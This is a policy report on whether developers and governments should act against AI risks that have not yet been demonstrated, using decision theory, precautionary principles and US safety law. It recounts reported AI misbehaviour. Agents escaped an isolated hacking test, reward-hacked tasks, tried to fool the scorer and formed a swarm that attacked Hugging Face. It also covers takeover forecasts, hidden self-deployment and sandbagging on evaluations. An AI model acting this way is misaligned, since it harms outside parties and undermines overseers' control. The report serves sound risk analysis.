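# Acting on an imminent AI risk before it has been demonstrated: the options of governments and developers

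## The danger and the possible responses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers, officials and company heads believe such models could soon cause a catastrophe, although none has done so yet. A developer or government that shares this belief has to choose between waiting for better evidence and acting on what it has. The possible actions range from monitoring a single model more closely to passing a law that halts a whole class of AI development. They differ in who has the power to take them, what burdens they impose and how hard they are to undo.

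The choice became practical in 2026. In July, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer) broke out of a test at the developer OpenAI and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, warned that a stronger group of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

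### From pretraining to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it. Further training then makes the model useful. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A well-known weakness of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. Developers also use this later training to work on alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend.

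The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model within the company. Staff may use it to write code or do research, and they also test it, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, to see its full abilities. The last stage is release, which may never happen. A company can sell access to a model that stays on its own servers and later withdraw that access, but it cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

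Someone can intervene at each of these points. A developer can delay pretraining, or a government can forbid it. During further training, the developer can pause a run or change what the training rewards. It can then limit who inside the company uses the model, monitor what the model does, and hold back the release. A rule that applied only at release, when the public first gets access to a model, would have missed the model that led the July attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Europe's rules may not cover it either, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

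### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs an online repository where people share AI models and datasets, had no part in the test that led to the attack. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some found ways around both restrictions.

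OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had set up an improvised message board, where they began to divide up work and sometimes described themselves as a "swarm". Over the next days, they broke into Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. They took control of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company that Fortune (2026) also listed among the targets, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that four public services besides Hugging Face had been within the agents' reach (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

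OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it admitted its part on 21 July. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn of its significance.

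OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and within hours they worked out how to produce the required string for any task by cheating. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the string, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to fooling it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the effort gained the agents nothing.

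Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope or unethical, but over 90 percent of those active on the board at its height joined anyway. Some also accepted a high risk of failing their own task so that the group could learn something. OpenAI quotes other agents that read the board and declined to take part. The outside investigation was limited. It lasted six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, although the investigators wrote that they had marked any removal important to their conclusions.

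The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes, however, that finding no bulk theft in the available logs does not prove that no data was taken. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full records, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The $100 million was a demand and is little guide to the size of the loss.

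### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same level of misalignment but greater abilities could seize "the entire internet" through a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller), and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Counted from the essay's publication, that means between March and September 2027.

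The essay does not set the argument out in numbered steps, but a catastrophe of this kind needs something like the following:

1. Agents at a leading developer formed a group that nobody had asked for and attacked outsiders. (Observed.)
2. The underlying fault is not peculiar to one company or one test. (Observed in part.)
3. The next models will be about as misaligned as this one. (Forecast.)
4. Within six to twelve months, models will be much better at hacking. (Forecast, from a trend.)
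5. With that ability, a swarm could seize a large part of the world's connected computers and hold on to them. (Forecast.)
6. Neither the developer nor outside defenders would stop it in time. (Forecast, and left implicit.)

Amodei supports the second premise by citing similar but milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. METR has documented dozens across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, also reports that agents filled a German programmers' wiki with roughly 18,000 posts and used at least ten more websites in the same way, and that RubyGems, a repository of software packages, was attacked in May. Researchers linked all of these cases to OpenAI's agents, so they are stronger evidence that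 the July incident was not isolated than that every developer has the problem to the same degree.

The third premise is harder to judge. OpenAI later found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that fed into the model. Researchers also doubt that better security alone will prevent a repeat, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). However, OpenAI now knows which behaviours to train against and has begun rewarding agents that stop when a task is impossible. Amodei bases the fourth premise on AI's growing role in building its successors.

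Security professionals mostly disputed the last two steps. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected their objections. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that a single takeover would be nearly impossible, as well as expensive. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed to running costs. An ordinary botnet runs cheaply on stolen devices, while an AI swarm needs a model and a great deal of computing power. A company that sells access to the model can cut the swarm off, and an attacker who uses an open model still has to pay for the hardware. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and objected that nobody had shown the steps from concept to reality. Researchers had already described the July attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable, according to *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin,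 2026).

Dhamani's objection weakens the phrase "the entire internet" more than it weakens the estimate of harm, since agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, as Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin. Lee's point about cost applies more strongly to criminals than to a swarm inside an AI company. In July OpenAI supplied the computing power without knowing what it was for, and although it could have stopped the agents at any moment, it began to do so only on 19 July. The agents did still depend on that computing power. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators.

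Much therefore depends on whether a future swarm could keep itself running. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, expects in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that within six months frontier agents will likely be able to set up a hidden and lasting deployment of themselves inside an AI company. In her personal view, the incident was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known half a year earlier to a full AI takeover. Her prediction would supply much of what Amodei's fifth and sixth steps lack, but it is a second forecast and rests largely on the same incident.

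The critics' best point may be that OpenAI was running its agents with reduced safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls around its public product could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also concluded that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own results, and a more capable model might hide its conduct better. If the results hold up, though, fairly modest measures would have prevented the July attack. That fits the general position of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy.

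The four forecasts are also less likely to all be right than any one of them is. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70 percent chance of being right, given the steps before it. The chance that all four are right is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. A 24 percent chance of a disaster on this scale would be alarming, but it would also mean that the disaster probably won't happen.

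### Demonstrated and judged risk

A risk is demonstrated when the harm has occurred, or when someone has reproduced every step leading to it in a test. A judged risk is one that people infer from partial evidence, such as near misses, capability trends and expert opinion.

The risk that a group of agents will break into an outside company without anyone's orders has been demonstrated, because it happened in July 2026. The risk of a botnet across much of the internet still rests on judgement. The July agents took the early steps towards one when they found one another, organised and got into other people's systems. Nobody has seen a swarm spread across different kinds of network, survive attempts to remove it and fund itself. A harmless test in a sealed copy of such networks could in principle show a swarm doing all this, and the risk would then count as demonstrated without a catastrophe.

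"Demonstrated" and "judged" describe the evidence for a risk, not the size or likelihood of the harm, so a demonstrated risk can be trivial and a judged one both grave and probable. The clearest evidence also doesn't always come last. Cotra doubts that there will be another warning as clear as this one, since later swarms may hide their activity better.

### The range of responses

Several responses were in use or under discussion by September 2026. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use software tools, paused some training, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Amodei proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing but not stopping capability gains so that safety work can keep up. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Sam Altman,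 OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed both ideas within hours. Franzen observed, however, that embedding evaluators does not by itself slow any training.

Governments also acted, and not always in response to the July attack. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In July, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

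The table ranks the main responses by how much development they stop, and for how many developers. The order is approximate because a long delay at one company can mean more lost time and money than a short moratorium. Reversing a response here means lifting it, which does not recover the time and money already lost.

| Response | What it involves | Who can act | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
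| More monitoring | Closer watch on training, testing and internal use | The developer, with or without embedded evaluators | Very easily; a developer can drop voluntary monitoring at any time |
| Restricted access | Fewer people, or fewer kinds of use | The developer, or a government by order | Easily, while the developer alone holds the weights |
| Delayed release | The public waits; internal use may go on | The developer | Easily; the developer can release the model later |
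| Delayed training | A planned or running training stage waits | The developer | Fairly easily, though restarting takes work and rivals may have moved ahead |
| Joint pacing | Several developers slow their capability gains together | Developers, in some forms only with government support | Easily in law if voluntary, since any member can leave; hard to rebuild afterwards |
| Mitigation requirements | Development or release goes on only with stated safeguards in place | A legislature, or a regulator with the necessary powers | Slowly for the rule itself; a developer frees its own model by meeting the conditions |
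| Emergency order | A government command to suspend, restrict or shut down a particular model at once | A government agency with legal authority | Quickly on paper, if the agency withdraws the order or a court blocks it; users may already have lost a service they rely on |
| Moratorium | A halt, for a fixed or open period, on a whole class of AI development | A legislature, or several governments by agreement | With difficulty if open-ended, since lifting it may take a new law or agreement; a fixed term runs out by itself |

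## When acting before proof is justified

A company that delays a model, or a government that restricts one, pays a cost now to reduce a harm that may never come. Decision theory offers a simple way to compare the two, using four quantities:

- p, the probability that the harm will occur if nobody acts
- L, the size of the loss if it does
- r, the share of the risk that the action removes
- C, the cost of the action

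Acting removes an expected loss of p × r × L, so it beats never acting when

p × r × L > C

### A worked case

Amodei fears a botnet that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose L is $500 billion, and a short delay in training, with stricter testing, would cost $5 billion and remove 20 percent of the risk. The $5 billion and the 20 percent are invented for illustration. If the harm were certain, the delay would be worth 20 percent of $500 billion, or $100 billion. It costs 5 percent of that, so it is worth taking if p is above 5 percent.

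If four forecasts each have a 70 percent chance of being right, p is about 24 percent, well above the threshold. At 50 percent each, p is about 6 percent and the delay is barely justified. At 40 percent each, p is under 3 percent and the delay is not justified. Moderate disagreement about each forecast can therefore lead people to opposite conclusions about whether to delay.

The value of r matters just as much, since a delay does not by itself make a model safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He believes an extra year or two would be useful now, because current models show the faults that researchers need to study. If he is wrong and the delay removes only 2 percent of the risk, p would have to exceed 50 percent to justify the delay.

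Much less evidence is enough to justify cheap measures. For example, closer monitoring that cost $100 million and removed 5 percent of the risk would be worthwhile at any p above 0.4 percent.

### The value of waiting

Acting now is better compared with waiting for better evidence than with never acting, because people can usually wait and act later. Suppose researchers are running a conclusive test of the botnet risk, and let h be the chance that a real harm occurs before they get the result. For simplicity, assume that the test is free and never wrong, and that the delay would cost the same and work equally well after the result.

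Waiting can then turn out in three ways. If there is no real danger, the test shows this and nobody pays anything. If the danger is real and the harm arrives first, society suffers the full loss. If it is real and the test finishes first, the decision-maker pays C and lives with whatever risk the action cannot remove. Acting now means paying C in every case. After the common terms cancel, acting now is the better choice when

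C < p × h × r × L + p × (1 − h) × C

The first term on the right is the protection lost by waiting, and the second is money the decision-maker would probably have to spend later anyway. With p at 10 percent, the expected total costs are as follows.

| Choice | Expected cost if h = 25% | Expected cost if h = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Act now | $45 billion | $45 billion |
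| Wait for the test | $42.9 billion | $47.6 billion |

When h is 25 percent, the right-hand side of the formula comes to $2.9 billion, less than the $5 billion cost, so waiting is better. When h is 75 percent, it comes to $7.6 billion, so acting now is better. The two options are equally good when h is about 47 percent. The likelihood and size of the danger are the same in both columns, and only the speed of the evidence differs.

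In practice, h has to cover the time until a response takes effect, which can be long after the test result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, notes that leading AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. A developer can stop its own training run within days. A legislature that waits for the same evidence may act far too late, so it has reason to start earlier.

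No real test is conclusive, either. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed in evaluations. Suppose the botnet test would miss 30 percent of real dangers. A missed danger does the same harm as one that arrives too soon, so an h of 25 percent would in effect become 47.5 percent, which is just enough to make acting now the better choice.

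A decision-maker can also take temporary measures while the evidence comes in. OpenAI paused parts of its AI development for two weeks after it judged an unreleased model to be a critical cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A pause like this has only small drawbacks, and it lowers h if the danger comes mainly from the paused model.

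### False alarms

With p at 10 percent and h at 75 percent, acting now is the right decision, even though nine times out of ten the harm would not have occurred even without action. Most justified precautions against unlikely disasters turn out to be unnecessary, just as most people who insure their house never have a fire. Across ten separate threats like this one, society would spend $50 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 billion, and about $45 billion of that spending would go toward threats that would never have caused harm.

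The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises a similar comparison that the philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes about climate change. In the case she calls "Unnecessary Expenditure", people take precautions that turn out to be pointless, wasting money that had better uses. In "Methane Nightmare", they take none, and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. She argues that the wasted money is by far the lesser injustice. Her argument is strong when the bad outcome is that extreme and the precaution costs only money. The botnet case is less extreme, and a false alarm about AI could also damage trust. A government that had restricted a model for no visible reason would find it harder to win support the next time. It might not even know that the alarm was false, because when no harm follows a precaution, the precaution may have prevented it or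 there may have been no threat.

Governments have acted too early on some risks and too late on others. The US government once treated encryption software as a danger, put export controls on it and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recounts. With asbestos, regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage. These cases don't show how often early action turns out to be needless, because people choose such cases to make a point.

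### What the rule leaves out

Expressing L in dollars suggests that the loss can be measured in money and repaired over time. That would not be true of mass deaths or a permanent loss of control over AI, which would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. The botnet falls somewhere in between. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards. Irreversibility can also be a reason not to act, since a badly designed law may last for decades. It favours steps that keep later choices open, such as a delay, over steps that don't, such as publishing a model's weights.

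The action may also create new risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that limits on who can build powerful AI would leave more of the economy dependent on a few models, so an attacker could exploit one flaw across many applications. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could normalize officials' use of emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. The expected cost of such side effects belongs in C. If the delay in the worked case added a 1 percent chance of another $100 billion harm, C would rise by $1 billion and the break-even p would rise from 5 to 6 percent.

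C should also include delayed benefits, which could be its largest item. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A cost of $5 billion might be reasonable for a brief delay at one company, but would be much too low for a long industry-wide slowdown. At $50 billion, p would have to exceed 50 percent to justify the action. Above $100 billion, no probability would justify the action unless it removed more of the risk.

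The developer bears most of the cost of a delay, while outsiders would bear most of the damage from a botnet. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because a company has too little reason to prevent harm to others. Suppose that a developer expected to bear a tenth of the $500 billion. Its break-even p would be 50 percent, compared with 5 percent for society as a whole. If p were between those figures, a developer that considered only its own interests would carry on even though the public would be better off if it stopped.

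The most basic objection is that nobody knows p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster needs either a set of similar past events, as car insurers have, or a reliable model, as astronomers have for asteroids. Forecasters have neither for human extinction caused by AI. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of it by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38 percent. The high end of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the low end of the other group's.

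Those figures concern extinction. The botnet is a smaller and nearer event, and there is more evidence to base an estimate on, including the July attack and a long history of ordinary botnets. Still, if estimates for it ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent, they would fall on both sides of the 5 percent break-even point. The formula would remain useful even then, because a government can ask whether p is clearly above or clearly below 5 percent without knowing its exact value. A government that declines to act is in effect assuming that p is below 5 percent.

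Narayanan and Kapoor also object that it is illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so a developer could properly delay its own model even when the evidence is too weak for a government to force the delay.

### The precautionary principle

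Environmental law has long dealt with harms whose probability is unknown. Many treaties and statutes rely on some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes weak versions from strong ones. The weak form holds only that a lack of certainty does not justify inaction. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, applies this to threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls for "cost-effective measures". The strong form requires regulation of any activity that might endanger people or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at great expense. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, written by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, is closer to the strong form because it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

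In the botnet case, the weak form rules out treating p as zero merely because the risk is unproven, but it does not settle whether a $5 billion delay is worth it. Sunstein, who finds the weak form sensible, suggests more research if the evidence is weak, public disclosure of the risk if it is somewhat stronger, and controls if it is stronger still. Similarly, the arithmetic above justifies monitoring once p reaches 0.4 percent, but the delay only once p reaches 5 percent.

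The strong form would require the delay as soon as the botnet was scientifically plausible, but Sunstein objects that it would also forbid the delay. Holding back a model could deprive hospitals of a tool for finding security flaws or let a less careful rival take the lead, which are also possible risks to health and safety. Because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, the strong form forbids them all. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, often the ones that come easily to mind. For example, an attack by rogue agents comes to mind much more easily than the harm from a medicine that arrives two years late.

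Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein has attacked a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein later proposed a version limited to catastrophes. This reply answers the charge of paralysis in the worked case, where the botnet would do far more damage than a short delay, but it depends on comparing the two harms.

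*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a rule about who must prove what, which pushes companies to research the dangers of their own products. For AI, the rule's effect would depend heavily on the standard of proof. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, so requiring a developer to prove that its agents would never form a hostile swarm would amount to a ban. If the developer had to prove only that it had contained and monitored the agents properly, the rule would be a mitigation requirement.

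Another way to make the principle precise is maximin, a decision rule that selects the option with the least bad worst case and needs no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defends it under four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
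3. The options that maximin rejects could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The botnet arguably meets the first and last conditions. The second is doubtful, because many people care a great deal about what faster AI progress might bring, and the world economy could recover even from a $500 billion loss. Gardiner's conditions fit human extinction much better.

Maximin also has an awkward result when a precaution may fail. Suppose that "removes 20 percent of the risk" means a one-in-five chance of preventing the botnet altogether. The possible losses, in billions of dollars, are then:

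| Choice | Harm comes only if nobody acts | No harm either way | Harm comes either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 5 | 5 | 505 |
| Do not act | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The worst outcome of acting is to pay for the delay and suffer the botnet anyway, so doing nothing is the better choice under maximin. If the delay made the damage 20 percent smaller, the worst outcome of acting would be a loss of $405 billion, and acting would be the better choice.

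Some scholars prefer minimax regret, which compares each outcome with the best that another choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. The largest regret from acting is the wasted $5 billion. The largest regret from not acting is $495 billion, so minimax regret favors the delay. But it would still favor the delay if the delay cost $200 billion and the chance of a botnet were one in a billion. To avoid this, its users have to exclude far-fetched threats, which requires at least a rough judgement of p.

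### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting can leave society exposed. They attribute the problem partly to gaps in the science, such as tests that predict real-world behaviour poorly, and partly to developers not sharing everything they know about their models. Few outsiders can check the results by building a comparable model, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

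Their report makes no policy recommendations, but its worked case shows the trade-off between the two dangers. Waiting is costly when h is high, and early action is wasteful when r is low. With h at 75 percent, the delay was worth taking at once. But if hasty design halved its effect, so that it removed only 10 percent of the risk, the right-hand side of the formula would fall from $7.6 billion to $3.9 billion, and waiting would be better even with h at 75 percent.

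*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding proof can keep the proof from appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, in case the documents turn up in court. A clean record can also mislead, as it did before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research for years to delay regulation.

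Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that these rules would lead to heavier regulation, as some fear, only if people found the evidence persuasive.

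A reporting rule might remove little of the botnet risk directly. It would be valuable because it would improve the estimate of p and produce a result sooner. If p is 10 percent, an immediate and conclusive answer would be worth $4.5 billion compared with acting at once, because it would save the cost of the delay in the nine cases out of ten where there is no danger. Real reports would be worth less, but they would also cost far less. OpenAI staff had seen an agent break its limits in late May. If they had been required to report it, outsiders might have paid attention before July.

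The historical examples may make the argument look stronger than it is. Tobacco companies demanded proof in bad faith, but that does not show that people who ask for it now are doing the same. The security professionals who doubted Amodei's forecast cited running costs and the variety of networks, and these objections deserve an answer whatever anyone's motives. Casper and colleagues make a good case that present evidence justifies registration and reporting, but not that it justifies a compulsory delay.

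### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather evidence, but they oppose drastic measures against what they call speculative risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a risk is speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. Waiting for more evidence is most valuable for this kind of risk, if there is time. The astronomers had seven years, but Amodei's forecast allows six to twelve months.

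They propose that governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means faster patching, rewards for people who report security flaws, and AI-assisted testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. Much of this would help even if the catastrophe never came. Suppose spending $5 billion this way removed only 10 percent of the botnet risk, half as much as the delay, but also prevented $4 billion of damage from ordinary attacks. The net cost would be $1 billion and the break-even p only 2 percent. If it prevented $5 billion of ordinary damage, the spending would cover its cost even with no botnet risk.

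Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls a government intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts an activity before harm has been shown, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also doubt that restrictions on AI would remain effective. Nuclear controls work in part because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but rivals can match a frontier model within months, so governments would need ever stricter controls to keep dangerous abilities out of reach.

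However, the essay is mainly about misuse, and the argument changes when a developer's own agents do the damage. In July, the company that ran the agents was also the one best placed to stop them, so an order to delay its training would not have burdened an uninvolved party. The spread of similar models also matters less if the danger over the next year comes from the few companies that can run thousands of frontier agents at once.

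Resilience is also slow to build. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and organisations, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. They accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run and early testing of new models could give defenders time to prepare. If hospitals and power companies needed two years to strengthen their systems and a capable swarm could appear within one, much of the investment would come too late to stop it. The main benefit of a short delay might then be the extra months it gave them.

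## What counts as imminent, and what should trigger action

Officials usually call a danger imminent when serious harm could arrive before better evidence or a slower response does. In ordinary speech, an imminent harm is about to happen, but US safety laws mostly apply the word to the risk, which can exist today even if the harm is years away. Congress wrote these laws for waste, pesticides, workplaces and consumer products, but courts and agencies have spent half a century working out what "imminent" requires.

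### Imminent risk and imminent harm

| Law | What the government must show | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), section 7003 | Waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), by its own order or by suing |
| Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act | An "imminent hazard": using a pesticide during the time needed to cancel its registration would be likely to cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment | The EPA, by suspending the registration, in an emergency before any hearing |
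| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13 | A danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it | The Labor Department, by asking a federal court for an order |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 12 | A product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury | The Consumer Product Safety Commission, by suing in federal court |

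In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court interpreted the same RCRA phrase where it appears in the part of the law that lets private parties sue. A restaurant company had cleaned up contaminated soil and then sued the previous owners to recover the cost. It lost because the soil was no longer dangerous by the time of the suit. The Court said the threat must exist now, although its impact may not be felt until later. Lower courts have also emphasized the word "may", so the government does not have to prove that anyone will be harmed.

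Under the pesticide law, a hazard is imminent if harm is likely during the time the ordinary cancellation procedure would take. In 1972, shortly before Congress wrote the present definition, a federal appeals court considered the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin. It said that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two needed for cancellation was enough, even without a crisis.

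Section 13 of the workplace law requires a similar comparison, but the period is shorter because ordinary enforcement is faster. Even so, the injury itself need not be imminent. Under the agency's guidance, a toxic substance can be an imminent danger if workers are breathing it now, although they may not fall ill for years. Courts have had fewer chances to interpret section 12 of the consumer law. The government used it in 1987 against makers of all-terrain vehicles, after hundreds of deaths, and the case ended in a settlement. Because section 12 refers to an "unreasonable" risk, the risk may also have to be weighed against the product's usefulness.

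The botnet that Amodei forecasts within six to twelve months would come soon enough to meet the pesticide test's time requirement. But that test also requires harm to be likely, so the botnet might fail it if the true probability were 24 percent or lower. RCRA's standard is easier to satisfy because it uses the word "may". However, a botnet that cost $500 billion and injured nobody would fall outside all four laws, because they protect health, safety or the environment. An AI law would therefore have to specify the kind of harm and how likely it must be, as well as the time period.

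### Lead in petrol and the Boeing 737 MAX

*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) shows how little proof a court may accept. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over several years. It acted under a law that let it control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the agency had to prove actual harm. The EPA could not isolate the harm from lead in petrol, because people also took in lead from food, water and paint.

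The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four. It held that danger combines probability with severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can count as much as a large chance of a lesser one. The EPA could rely on trends, theoretical projections and preliminary data, but not on guesses. Later evidence supported the agency, with the average level of lead in Americans' blood falling by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as the use of leaded petrol declined. The decision is a better precedent for gradual restrictions than for a sudden shutdown, because refiners had years to adjust.

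The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited much longer with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data caused the plane's software to push the nose down. Within weeks, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The agency let the plane keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software.

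The 737 MAX had its second fatal crash on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines flight went down, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed. On 12 March the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested a link between the two accidents, and kept it grounded for 20 months. It had estimated the risk before the second crash but had not grounded the plane in response. Governments and developers that set triggers for acting on AI risk need to decide in advance what action such an estimate would require.

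### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold triggers a response when a model can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. Developers set most of these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards each threshold requires. They usually test their own models and judge the results themselves. Laws often use the computing power used in training as a substitute for capability, because regulators can define it precisely and developers can estimate it before training starts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a rule can cover a large but harmless model and miss a smaller, dangerous one.

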